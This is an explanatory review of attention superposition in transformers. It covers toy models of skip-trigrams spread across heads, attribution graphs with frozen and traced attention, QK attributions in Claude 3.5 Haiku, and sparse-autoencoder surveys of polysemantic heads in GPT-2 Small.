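# Attention superposition and the interpretation of transformer attention heads

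## What does an attention head do, and what is attention superposition?

Transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models, move information between words using units called attention heads. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms people can follow, have usually explained these heads one at a time. Attention superposition is the hypothesis that a model can carry out more attention behaviours than it has heads by spreading each behaviour over several heads. If that is right, a researcher who studies a single head will find fragments of several behaviours but no complete one.

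### One head's computation

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. At each token position, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and then turns the logits into probabilities.

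Only the attention layers carry information from one position to another. Each contains several heads working in parallel: 12 per layer in the small model Pythia-160M and 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, according to He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. Write x_q for the residual stream at the current token (the "query" position) and x_k for the residual stream at a token the head might read from (a "key" position, which is either earlier or the current token itself). One head then does three things:

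1. It computes an attention score for each key position: `score(q,k) = x_q^T W_QK x_k`. The matrix W_QK is the product of the head's query and key weights, `W_Q^T W_K`.
2. It applies softmax to the scores, which makes them positive and makes them sum to one: `A(q,k) = exp(score(q,k)) / sum over j of exp(score(q,j))`. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These weights are the attention pattern.
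3. It adds a weighted sum to the residual stream at the current token: `output(q) = sum over k of A(q,k) W_OV x_k`. The matrix W_OV is the product of the output and value weights, `W_O W_V`.

W_QK therefore determines where the head attends, and W_OV determines what it moves once it attends. Researchers call the two the QK circuit and the OV circuit. Elhage and colleagues justify studying them separately with a thought experiment. Run the model once and record every attention pattern. Then run it again with the recorded patterns held fixed. In a model made only of attention layers, the second run is a linear function of the tokens, and the OV circuits account for all of it. (Attribution graphs, a later tool, rely on the same frozen attention patterns.)

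The separation between the QK and OV circuits is limited because softmax weights sum to one, so a high score for one token reduces the attention on all the others. What a head writes about a given token can therefore depend on which other tokens are in the text, even though the OV circuit does not take them as input.

### Why researchers study single heads

The head became the usual unit of analysis partly because its contribution to a layer's output can be separated exactly from those of the other heads. Programmers normally stack the results of all the heads and multiply the stack by one large output matrix, but Elhage and colleagues showed that this equals running each head by itself and summing the outputs. A researcher can therefore remove one head's contribution and observe what changes. Each head also reads from and writes to only a small part of the residual stream, often 64 or 128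 dimensions, which suggests that it has a narrow job.

Some attention heads appear to have an identifiable function. The best-known example is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has already occurred. If "Harry Potter" appears earlier in a text, the head helps the model predict "Potter" after the next "Harry". In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) identified "subject heads" in Pythia-2.8b that extract facts about whatever a prompt mentions. One such head promotes "basketball" after Michael Jordan's name even when the prompt is about his country. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) observe that most earlier work on attention treats heads as its primary units, and this practice continues. *Causal Head Gating*, for instance, sorts the heads of Llama 3 models by whether they are facilitating, interfering or irrelevant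 for a given task.

### Superposition among neurons

Doubts about interpreting individual attention heads grew out of earlier doubts about interpreting individual neurons. Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for a direction in a model's activations that stands for something recognisable, such as a person or a programming language. Language models probably have too few neurons to give each feature its own. As Elhage and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition*, the models demonstrably recognise little-known people, and there are presumably more such people than the models have neurons.

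Superposition is a proposed explanation of how a model can represent more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to each other, but it can have many more that are nearly so. A model can assign features to these nearly perpendicular directions, though two features will then interfere somewhat whenever they occur together. This works well when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because they then rarely occur together.

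To undo superposition, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that reconstructs a model's activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large dictionary. They judge it by L0, the average number of features active at once, and by normalised MSE (mean squared error), the share of the signal that the reconstruction misses. Allowing more active features generally lowers the error, so neither number means much alone. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues therefore compare methods by the L0 each needs to reach the same error.

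### The skip-trigram model of May 2023

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, a collection of informal research notes, Jermyn, Olah and Henighan proposed that a model could crowd attention behaviours into heads in the same way. Their test case was the skip-trigram, written [A]...[B] → [C], which is a rule to predict token C when the current token is B and token A occurred somewhere earlier.

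A single head handles some sets of skip-trigrams badly. Elhage and colleagues had already met the problem in a one-layer language model. If one head raises the probability of both "keep… in mind" and "keep… at bay", it must also raise "keep… in bay" and "keep… at mind". The 2023 model isolates this defect. Take two skip-trigrams that start from the same token:

- [0]...[1] → [4]
- [0]...[2] → [5]

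Suppose a head attends to [0] from both [1] and [2]. Its OV circuit receives only the residual stream at [0], so it produces the same vector in both cases. The QK circuit can scale that vector but not change its direction, so the head cannot favour [4] in one case and [5] in the other. Anthropic called such skip-trigrams "OV-incoherent".

The researchers trained small one-layer transformers on random sequences in which certain OV-incoherent skip-trigrams occurred more often than they would by chance. When there were more of these skip-trigrams than heads, the models spread each one over at least two heads.

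*Gated Attention Blocks*, a later project from a research training programme, describes a way such sharing could work, with three skip-trigrams in two heads. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that when head 1 attends to [0], it changes the logits of three candidate tokens X, Y and Z by +2, −2 and +1, and that head 2 changes them by −2, +2 and +1. If only head 1 attends, the prediction is X, and if only head 2 attends, it is Y. If both attend, the effects on X and Y cancel and the prediction is Z, with +2.

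An attention feature is a single attention behaviour, with its own rule for where to attend and what to move. (Anthropic wrote "attentional feature", while He and colleagues prefer "attention unit".) Attention superposition is the hypothesised storage of more attention features than there are heads, by spreading each feature over several heads. A polysemantic head, which carries out several unrelated behaviours, is not necessarily an example, because it may carry out each of them without help from any other head. Four heads might also share one behaviour simply to move more information, without storing any extra features. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore reserve the term for layers that implement more computations than the number of heads sharing them, and they note that this might not happen in general.

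### The July 2023 correction

The algorithm that the models in the first note had learned was not yet understood when the note appeared. Two months later, Conerly, Jermyn and Olah explained a simpler, two-head version in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023). Two heads can handle a large number of OV-incoherent skip-trigrams with zero loss.

The solution uses two heads, neither of which has to fetch the answer from [0]. The predicting head always attends to the current token, so its OV circuit receives [1] or [2] and can easily favour [4] or [5]. By itself, this head would be wrong whenever [0] is missing from the text, so a second, cancelling head corrects it.

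| Is [0] in the text? | Current token | Predicting head | Cancelling head | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | [1] | attends to [1], raises [4] | attends to [0], writes nothing | predicts [4] |
| Yes | [2] | attends to [2], raises [5] | attends to [0], writes nothing | predicts [5] |
| No | [1] | attends to [1], raises [4] | attends to [1], lowers [4] equally | no preference |
| No | [2] | attends to [2], raises [5] | attends to [2], lowers [5] equally | no preference |

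Softmax makes the cancelling head's attention depend on whether [0] is present. The head gives [0] a higher score than the current token, so it attends entirely to [0] when [0] is present and to the current token otherwise. Additional skip-trigrams that start with [0] require more entries in the two OV circuits but no more heads.

Anthropic reported that heads in trained models divided the work less neatly, with each handling a subset of the skip-trigrams. Even so, Anthropic was no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the best description of its example, at least in the strict sense of features as directions in activation space.

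Critics outside Anthropic were blunter, arguing that the researchers had misread the algorithm. They said the task falls naturally into two jobs and a model with two heads does one job with each, so there is no superposition. The criticism is largely right, and it exposes a difficulty for the whole hypothesis. The two heads store dozens of behaviours if we count skip-trigrams, but only two if we count steps of the algorithm. Researchers therefore need the right list of features to tell whether a layer holds "more features than heads", and they will have the wrong list if they have misunderstood the algorithm.

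However, the May note's practical warning still holds after the correction, because examining a single head can be misleading even without superposition in the strict sense. Someone who examined only the predicting head would conclude that the model predicts [4] after every [1], which is false when [0] is absent.

### Two replacement models

Greenspan and Wynroe built a different toy model in 2023, in which the difficulty comes from the tokens the heads read from. Each sequence contains two signal tokens drawn from 1 to 4 (possibly the same one twice), some noise, and a final token 0, where the model must identify the pair. There are ten possible pairs, and two heads solve the task perfectly. Greenspan and Wynroe called this "OV-coherent" because the current token is always the same, and what a head should copy depends on tokens it is not attending to.

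In the learned solution, each head ranks the signals and attends only to the highest-ranked one present. One head ranks them 2, 3, 4, 1 and the other 1, 4, 3, 2. When a sequence contains 3 and 4, the first head attends to 3. It would have attended to 2 if 2 were present, so 2 must be absent, and the head supports only the pairs 3-3, 3-4 and 3-1. The second head attends to 4, which rules out 1, so it supports only 4-4, 4-3 and 4-2. The only pair that both heads support is 3-4.

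But a single head with at least four dimensions can also solve the task in this example. It attends equally to all the signals and, for each one, adds support for every pair that contains it. The correct pair then gets the most support. So the task requires neither two heads nor superposition, although the heads in the trained solution clearly do interfere with each other.

Anthropic's second attempt avoids the dispute over how to count features by fixing the number in advance. In *Circuits Updates* (January 2024), Jermyn, Olah and Conerly began with five "true" attention features, each equivalent to one head with its own OV weights. For every training example, they generated a random residual stream and a random attention pattern for each feature, applied all five features, and passed the result through a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. A smaller model then had to reproduce the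 output with two heads. It received the five patterns and learned a single mixing matrix that combined the patterns and the OV weights into two of each.

A little algebra shows what the small model is up against. The mixing matrix assigns each feature i a pair of numbers, m_i, which is a point in the plane. Multiplying out the two heads gives, before the ReLU:

`output = sum over i and j of (m_i · m_j) × (what feature j moves, along the pattern of feature i)`

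The terms with i = j are the wanted features. The others are interference, in which one feature's content moves according to another feature's pattern. Five arrows in a plane cannot all be at right angles to one another, so a model that keeps all five must have some interference. If the arrows had equal length and even spacing, the interference terms would have a weight of 0.31 for neighbouring arrows and −0.81 for the rest, compared with 1 for the wanted terms.

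When the researchers plotted the five points, the arrangement strongly resembled the geometry of features in the 2022 work on neurons. It appeared when the OV circuits were sparse, but with dense OV circuits they tended to see no sign of superposition. The algebra suggests that this is because a dense OV circuit reads and writes nearly everywhere, so every interference term does damage, whereas sparse circuits mostly do not overlap.

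This is the best of the toy demonstrations because there were clearly more than two features. Its weakness is that the small model is given its attention patterns and can mix them with any weights, including negative ones. A real head has to compute its pattern from scores, through a softmax that never produces a negative weight. The experiment shows that training can pack five attention features into two heads under favourable conditions, but not whether language models contain sparse attention features of this kind, or how many. That evidence can only come from trained language models, where Jermyn and colleagues later looked for it.

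### Gated attention blocks

Toy models are still useful for testing remedies, because the researcher knows the true behaviours. *Gated Attention Blocks* replaces an attention layer with a wider one and trains it to reproduce the original's outputs. Each head in the new layer also has a gate, which multiplies its attention pattern by a number between 0 and 1 for each pair of positions. Training penalises the layer when several heads open their gates for the same pair, which favours giving each behaviour its own head.

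Their main example was a one-layer model with four heads, trained on five OV-incoherent skip-trigrams. Four of the skip-trigrams were each held in a single head, and the fifth was spread over all four heads. After training, an eight-head gated layer held each skip-trigram in one head. The researchers checked this by setting the outputs of the other heads to zero, in every combination, and the model still ranked the right token first.

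The result is encouraging but narrow. The researchers did not extensively compare their layer with an ordinary one of eight heads, so the extra heads might account for some of the improvement. They did not test the method on the Greenspan and Wynroe form, where heads interfere while attending to different tokens and the penalty may not apply. They also did not work out how the original four heads computed their answers, which is a serious omission given the July correction. If the original layer used something like a predicting head and a cancelling head, a gated layer with one skip-trigram per head would match its outputs but use a different algorithm.

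## Can attribution graphs explain why a model attends where it does?

Toy models show what a few heads can learn under controlled conditions. To study how a real language model handles a particular prompt, researchers often draw an attribution graph, which shows how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. Anthropic's first attribution graphs, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues presented in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), treated every attention pattern as fixed, so they could show what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. A later extension explains much of why individual heads attend where they do, but it does not address attention superposition.

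### How an attribution graph works

Besides attention layers, a transformer has multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token position separately. Their neurons are hard to interpret, so Ameisen and colleagues replaced the layers with transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so it can stand in for the layer. Anthropic used a cross-layer version, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. When the 10-million-feature transcoder replaced the 18-layer model's MLP layers, the top prediction stayed the same on about half of the test prompts.

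Because that match is imperfect, the researchers make two adjustments for each prompt. They add back the transcoder's errors as unexplained "error nodes", and they freeze the attention patterns and the scaling factors that normalise the residual stream at their values from the original run. The result reproduces the model's output on that prompt exactly. An edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight `a_s × w(s→t)`, where a_s is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the combined strength of all the paths from s to t.

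Freezing the attention patterns makes it possible to give each edge a single weight. A feature at an earlier token can affect a later token by being part of what a head moves or by changing where the head attends. No single number would describe the second effect, because it depends on everything else in the residual stream at both positions and, because of the softmax, on every other position the head could have attended to. Once the pattern is constant, attention becomes linear, as in the thought experiment by Elhage and colleagues. Doubling a source feature then doubles its contribution, and the edges into a feature add up exactly to its input.

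### What frozen patterns hide

An attribution graph of this kind does not show why a head attended to a particular token. It also does not show which heads carried a connection, because each edge sums over every possible path. Ameisen and colleagues chose case studies where the missing information mattered little, but they found many prompts for which its absence made the graphs "essentially useless".

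One example was the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has a direct edge from "Sally" features on the earlier token to the output "Sally", so it explains only that the model predicted "Sally" because "Sally" was in the text. It leaves out the interesting step, in which an induction head attends to the token that came after the previous "Aunt". Researchers could already explain that step in small models, so Ameisen and colleagues conceded that their graph might even count as a regression.

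In another prompt, the model had to choose the year World War II ended from 1776, 1945 and 1865, labeled A, B and C. The main path in the graph ran through a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". The graph didn't show how the model picked out 1945 as the right answer, because that choice lay in where the model attended. Frozen attention patterns can also make an input look irrelevant. When the model abbreviated "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph, and the researchers suspected that it acted mainly by changing attention patterns.

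Researchers still commonly freeze attention when they build attribution graphs. In a 2025 review by people at five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues reported that several groups had reimplemented attribution graphs but nobody had yet reproduced the attention extension on open models. The appendix of *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) describes graphs built with the open-source Circuit Tracer library, also with attention frozen.

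In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues expected that someone would eventually explain attention patterns by studying each head's QK circuit, but warned that this could mislead if there is attention superposition.

Freezing attention patterns and attention superposition are different problems. Researchers choose to freeze the patterns, which would hide the reasons for attention even in a model where every head had only one job. Superposition, if it exists, is a property of the model and would remain even after someone had explained every pattern. Explaining a head's pattern is also not enough to interpret the head on its own. In Anthropic's July 2023 toy model, for example, the predicting head's pattern is trivial to explain, but the head is misleading when read without the cancelling head.

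### QK attributions

Four months after the first graphs, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, described a way to put the missing information back. It relies on the fact that a head's attention score, `x_q^T W_QK x_k`, is linear in the residual stream at each of the two positions. An SAE writes each residual stream as a sum of features plus a bias b and an error e:

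`x_q = sum over i of a_i f_i + b + e_q` and `x_k = sum over j of a_j f_j + b + e_k`

Here a_i is the activation of feature i and f_i is its direction. Multiplying out gives:

`score(q,k) = sum over i and j of a_i a_j f_i^T W_QK f_j + terms with a bias or an error`

Each term in the sum corresponds to a pair of features, one on the query side and one on the key side. Kamath and colleagues call these terms QK attributions, sort them by size, and examine the largest.

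A variant of the Aunt Sally prompt with "Aunt Mary Sue" shows why it helps to look at pairs. The prompt ends with "Aunt Mary", and the model completes it with "Sue". Suppose that two features are active at the final "Mary" and two at "Sue", with the activations in brackets. All the numbers here are invented:

| Query-side feature | Key side: "token after 'Mary'" (1.5) | Key side: "name of an aunt or uncle" (2) |
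|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (2) | 2 × 1.5 × 1.0 = 3.0 | 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 |
| "name of an aunt or uncle" (1) | 1 × 1.5 × (−0.2) = −0.3 | 1 × 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 |

The last number in each product is f_i^T W_QK f_j, the strength with which the head matches that pair. The four terms add up to 4.7, and if the bias and error terms contribute another 0.3, the score is 5.0. Most of the score comes from the top left and bottom right terms, so two separate feature pairs lead the head to attend to "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found this pattern in the real model, where the cross terms were weak. The matrix of attributions therefore had a rank of at least 2, so no single query direction paired with a single key direction could account for it. They add that this is still much simplified, since several other kinds of pair also contributed.

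### Head loadings

Knowing why a head attended is useful only if the head mattered, so the researchers also split each edge by head. The share that head h carries is its head loading:

`loading(h) = a_s a_t (f_t^T W_OV f_s) × A(t,s)`

W_OV and A are the head's OV matrix and attention pattern. The expression in brackets measures how much of the target feature the head writes when it reads the source feature, and A(t,s) is how strongly the head attends from the target's position to the source's. The loadings of all the heads in the layer sum to the attention part of the edge. The rest of the edge goes through the MLP or stays in the residual stream.

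This calculation is impractical with ordinary transcoder graphs because two features may be many layers apart, and the number of routes between them grows exponentially with the number of layers. With 12 heads per layer, information can cross each layer in 13 ways (through one of the heads or past all of them), which gives over 370,000 routes across five layers. Kamath and colleagues avoided this problem by placing features at every layer, so that no edge can pass through a chain of heads.

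The researchers tried three approaches. Multi-token transcoders replace the attention layer with features that several heads can carry, and attention-output SAEs add features at the output of each attention layer. In both cases, errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the attributions. The researchers therefore settled on SAEs trained on the residual stream at each layer. With this approach, attributions through MLP layers are no longer linear, so an edge may describe the model's behaviour only very close to the prompt being studied.

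### What the method found in Claude 3.5 Haiku

On the Aunt Sally prompt, a small set of heads carried "Sally" forward to the last token. Their QK attributions suggested that they followed two overlapping rules, attending to any name and attending especially to the names of aunts and uncles. Earlier heads had set this up by attending from "Sally" to the first "Aunt", which left a feature on "Sally" meaning roughly "the previous token was Aunt".

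To test this, the researchers chose the heads with high loadings, roughly 3 to 10% of all heads, and turned down the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" only in those heads' QK circuits. The OV circuits still received their usual input. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. This is good evidence that those features guide the attention, because nothing else about the token had changed.

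The number of heads is harder to interpret. Kamath and colleagues suspect that they had to edit so many because heads in later layers compensate, with one head starting to attend to "Sally" when another stops. When they held the patterns of all the unedited heads fixed, they needed to edit fewer than half as many heads for the same effect. They did not investigate further, but the result complicates testing heads one at a time, because removing a head that contributes to the behaviour may change nothing if a backup takes over. A long list of heads also doesn't prove that they share one behaviour in superposition, because some may only be backups.

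The heads that selected the answer to the World War II question matched key-side "correct answer" features with query-side features for being about to answer a multiple-choice question. A general query-side bias also favoured correct answers in any context. The researchers confirmed the role of the "correct answer" features by turning them down on option B and up on option A or C, which changed the model's answer. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) later found that one of these heads has a broader role on ordinary text, and that answering such questions is only one instance of it.

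In the most surprising case, a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow, Kamath and colleagues found "concordance heads", which attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and "discordance heads", which do so when the two don't fit. Banana and yellow features together raise the attention scores of the concordance heads and lower those of the discordance heads, while banana and red features do the reverse. The concordance heads then write a feature for plausible properties, and the discordance heads write one for discordant statements. Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

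A graph with frozen attention patterns would have missed this almost entirely. Similar "banana" features fed into the "plausible" feature in one prompt and the "discordant" feature in the other, and the visible difference was which heads carried them. When the researchers replaced a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the query-side input to these heads, attention shifted from the concordance heads to the discordance heads, and the answer changed from yes to no. Scaling up the output of one head of either kind could also flip the answer, although changing it from no to yes required more scaling. The same heads seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23, where they matched features for numbers five apart with the "5" in the question.

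This result strongly supports studying heads individually, since each head has a describable job and can affect the answer alone. However, scaling up a head shows what its output could do at an artificial strength. At normal strength, several such heads may contribute together, and combining them did strengthen the effect.

### What QK attributions still miss

QK attributions explain a token's score, but the attention it receives also depends on the other tokens' scores. In the invented example, "Sue" had a score of 5. It would receive about 95% of the attention if the only other token had a score of 2, but about 5% if that token had a score of 8. The table of attributions for "Sue" would be the same in both cases. Researchers can inspect the other positions by hand, but Kamath and colleagues had no automatic way to find the competing tokens that matter. Luger and colleagues still list this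 as an open problem. They note that heads could use the competition to give some tokens priority over others, as the cancelling head in the 2023 toy model does.

Error nodes are another obstacle. Kamath and colleagues traced the "correct answer" features back to features for 1945 and for the end of World War II, but could go no further because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens. Lindsey and colleagues found that errors block the important paths in many graphs. The case studies also leave out position, which many models build into the attention score separately from the residual stream. If a text mentions two aunts, for example, the attributions do not explain why the model would attend more to the more recent one.

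Head loadings show when several heads carry the same edge, but the researcher also still gets a separate list of feature pairs for each head. In an example from *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), more than forty heads were needed to account for 80% of the attribution score in an ordinary GPT-2 model, compared with five in a version trained to attend sparsely. Heads with similar lists are easy to group, but if the lists make sense only in combination, QK attributions offer no way to combine them.

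### Other ways to take apart the QK circuit

QK attributions depend on features that an SAE has already found, but other researchers have looked for the relevant directions directly in the queries, keys or weights. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start with a feature they already suspect is involved. They collect keys that match the query on that feature and keys that do not, with everything else as similar as possible. For each group they average the products of query and key vectors, then subtract one average from the other. The difference is the part of the head's matching that depends on the feature, and its rank shows how many directions the feature occupies.

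In Llama 3.1-8B, they applied this to heads that pick out the items of a requested category from a list. Each of five categories, such as fruits or animals, took up a single direction. Swapping the category components of two tokens moved much, but not all, of the attention from one to the other, so the head must also have used something else. Other heads, which had to find the box containing an object, used both the order of the boxes (two or three directions) and the identity of the object (nine or ten). The method needs no SAE and gives a direct estimate of how much of a score remains unexplained. But it finds only what researchers think to look for and examines one head at a time.

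Singular value decomposition requires no such guess. It rewrites W_QK as a sum of rank-1 pieces, each of which pairs one query direction with one key direction. On a task in which GPT-2 small must work out who received an object, *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) found that 20 or fewer of a head's 64 pieces usually sufficed to account for a score, and often only two or three. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026), Franco, Loughridge and Crovella explained that when a head learns to respond to a pair of features, training tends to align a piece of W_QK with that pair. When they randomly rotated the directions in Pythia-160M, the sparsity disappeared, so it was not just a result of W_QK having a few dominant pieces.

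However, the pieces are always at right angles to one another, and a head has at most as many pieces as dimensions. If a head uses more features than it has pieces, some features must share a piece. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella also limited their study to single heads and left open whether heads coordinate their use of these directions.

A newer tracing method partly answers this question. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace which earlier components wrote the signals that made a head attend to a token. They remove signals until the attention weight after the softmax falls below a threshold, so their method takes competing tokens into account. In one GPT-2 trace, four different heads had written the same signal, "second item in a parallel pair", onto a name that a later head then attended to. The method can thus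 reveal that several heads contribute to one signal, although it still analyses the head that reads the signal in isolation. In an automatic test, short descriptions fitted 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, but only 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, also use singular vectors to label heads automatically, and they too work with the matrices of individual heads.

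Anthropic had tried to learn the pairs directly. In April 2025, Jermyn and colleagues reported "QK diagonalization", in which one encoder turns a head's queries into features and another does the same for its keys. Each query feature can interact only with the key feature of the same index, which avoids the huge table of possible pairs. The researchers trained the system to reproduce the head's pattern after the softmax. With rank-1 features, they struggled to bring the normalised MSE down to about 0.25 while keeping L0 well below the head's dimension. About 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, however many features they added. Some of these were quite specific, such as one for induction on surnames. The researchers suspected that rank-1 pairs are too small a unit for attention patterns, and turned to features of higher rank.

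Follow-up experiments let each feature read from and write to all the heads in a layer, so that it could in principle capture a behaviour that spans heads. The additional features mostly cancelled out, with half raising scores and half lowering them. Bushnaq and colleagues did find such a behaviour by splitting the query and key weights of a whole layer into rank-1 pieces that can extend over several heads. In a model with 67 million parameters, removing a single query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head of the layer that had attended to them strongly. A method that examines each W_QK separately would have described that behaviour once for each head.

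## Does one attention head do one thing?

QK attributions can explain why a head attended to a token in one prompt, but the same head may do something different on other text. Studies of GPT-2 Small and Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest that many heads do several unrelated things, including most heads in GPT-2 Small. Such polysemantic heads are not enough to show that attention superposition exists.

### A survey of every head in GPT-2 Small

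The most systematic attempt to list what each head does uses SAEs. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained one for each of GPT-2 Small's 12 attention layers. The SAEs were trained on the heads' outputs just before the layer's output matrix. Each head's output there is a vector of 64 numbers, a sum of information from the tokens it attends to, weighted by its attention pattern. They joined the vectors of all 12 heads in a layer end to end so that the SAE could also find features that several heads write together.

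Joining the vectors also shows which heads a feature comes from. Every feature in the SAE has a direction, d_i, and each block of 64 numbers in that direction belongs to a known head. The length of a block is a rough measure of how strongly the head writes the feature, so the share of feature i that belongs to head k is:

`share(i,k) = ||d_i,k|| / sum over j of ||d_i,j||`

If two heads have blocks of length 0.8 and 0.6 and the rest have none, for example, the shares are 57% and 43%.

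The researchers could interpret about 80% of the features on average, in samples of 30 per layer. Some features responded to a general property of the text, such as being about pets, and others to a narrow pattern, such as text where "board" would come next by induction.

Krzyzanowski then inspected the ten features with the highest shares for each of the 144 heads. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads. Another 8 heads had one or two exceptions, 4 had exactly two kinds of feature, and the remaining 118 were more mixed. Kissane and colleagues therefore estimated that at least 90% of the heads are polysemantic.

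That figure is less precise than it looks. Ten features are very few when the dictionary for layer 5 alone has more than 44,000, so a head with ten related features may well have other roles. This is why Kissane and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound. The count also depends on how broadly the annotator describes a role. All ten features of one head tracked the subject of the text, and Krzyzanowski labelled it polysemantic because some of the subjects were unrelated. Kissane and colleagues accept that it could equally be a general "context" head. Counting the eight heads with minor exceptions as having one role would lower the estimate to 85%. It seems safe to conclude that most heads in this model have several roles, but the exact percentage is unreliable.

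The researchers confirmed one case without using SAEs. The top features of head 10.2 (layer 10, head 2) suggested that it does two unrelated tasks: copying digits from earlier in a text and completing the random-looking characters in web addresses. The researchers wrote test prompts for each task and removed the heads of layer 10 one at a time. In both tests, removing head 10.2 damaged the model's predictions most.

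### What the features added to earlier work on heads

The survey also helped explain why models have several induction heads that seem redundant. GPT-2 Small has two in layer 5. The top features of head 5.1 mostly involved longer repetitions, in which at least two tokens in a row match an earlier passage. On random repeated sequences, when only one token matched, head 5.1 gave less than 0.3 of its attention to the token that induction predicts, but it gave over 0.7 when two or more matched. Head 5.5 gave that token about 0.7 of its attention with a single match.

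The difference also appeared in ordinary text. Kissane and colleagues found passages with longer matches and changed one token so that only the last token still matched. Head 5.1's average attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43. Calling both "induction heads" therefore hides a real difference between them.

Another case involves how GPT-2 Small predicts names. When a prompt introduces "John and Mary" and later breaks off as John is giving something to someone, the model predicts "Mary". Earlier work had shown that induction heads send later heads a "positional signal" about the repeated name, but not what information it carried. Three features in layer 5 suggested that the signal encodes whether the name first appeared before or after "and".

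To test this, the researchers replaced the outputs of the induction layers at the repeated name with outputs from altered prompts. The model kept 93% of its preference for the right name when the altered prompts had different names in different positions but kept their order around "and". It kept just 43% when the only change was from "and" to "alongside".

These results provide little evidence about attention superposition. A feature that all 12 heads wrote equally would have a share of about 8% in each, so it would rank far below the features that one head dominates, which the survey is designed to find. Kissane and colleagues state that the survey cannot detect a head's part in superposition.

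### Attention-output SAEs in attribution graphs

In April 2025, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic reported adding features from attention-output SAEs to their attribution graphs. The added features showed at which layer and token position information moved, which an ordinary graph leaves out. The team found this "moderately useful", but less so than they had expected, because the new features often resembled ones already in the graph or were easy to guess from them.

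The SAEs also do not explain attention patterns, since they describe the heads' outputs, which are computed after the patterns form. Their features are not tied to fixed heads, because different heads can contribute to the same feature on different prompts. This is a problem for the GPT-2 survey, which gave each head one share of a feature for all prompts. Kissane and colleagues could split a feature's activation by head on a single prompt, but they ranked features for the survey by the fixed shares.

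Each SAE feature also writes in only one direction, whereas copying requires many. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of induction features, each for a different token. Luger and colleagues point out that such a group might be better understood as a single behaviour. The number of SAE features that belong to a head is therefore a poor guide to how many things it does.

Many features in these SAEs are also "dead", meaning they never activate on a sample of 10 million tokens, which makes training unusually wasteful. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) traced much of the problem to the small number of dimensions that attention outputs occupy. They measured this with the effective rank, which counts the directions in which activations vary, giving less weight to those with little variation. The effective rank is 4 if activations vary equally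 in four directions, but close to 1 if nearly all the variation is in one of them.

Across several model families, the effective rank of attention outputs was about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, 39% of the attention output's dimensions were enough to recover over 99% of its benefit to the model's predictions, while MLP outputs and the residual stream needed more than 95% of theirs.

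An SAE's features normally start in random directions, many of which are directions where attention outputs hardly vary. When Wang and colleagues started the features in directions where the outputs do vary, and also changed the training optimiser, dead features fell from 87% to below 1% of the total in an SAE with a million features. This makes large SAEs much more practical, but it does not help them explain attention patterns.

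Wang and colleagues suggest attention superposition as an intuitive explanation for the low rank, since heads in superposition would write to overlapping sets of directions. However, heads with separate functions could also write to the same directions, so low rank is weak evidence for superposition. Wang and colleagues also found that the layer's output matrix accounts for much of the low rank by compressing the heads' outputs.

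### Three heads on ordinary text

SAEs trained on a whole layer give an indirect view of its heads. In May 2026, Anthropic released HeadVis, a tool for directly examining a head's attention over a broad sample of text. Luger and colleagues applied it to several heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including two that researchers had already explained using narrow tasks.

Anthropic first studied one early-layer head because it helps measure the width of a line by attending from one newline to a previous one. On ordinary text, the same head does at least two other things. The model's tokenizer splits each year from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, and the head attends from "776" to "1" in "1776". It also connects the pieces of long words, attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

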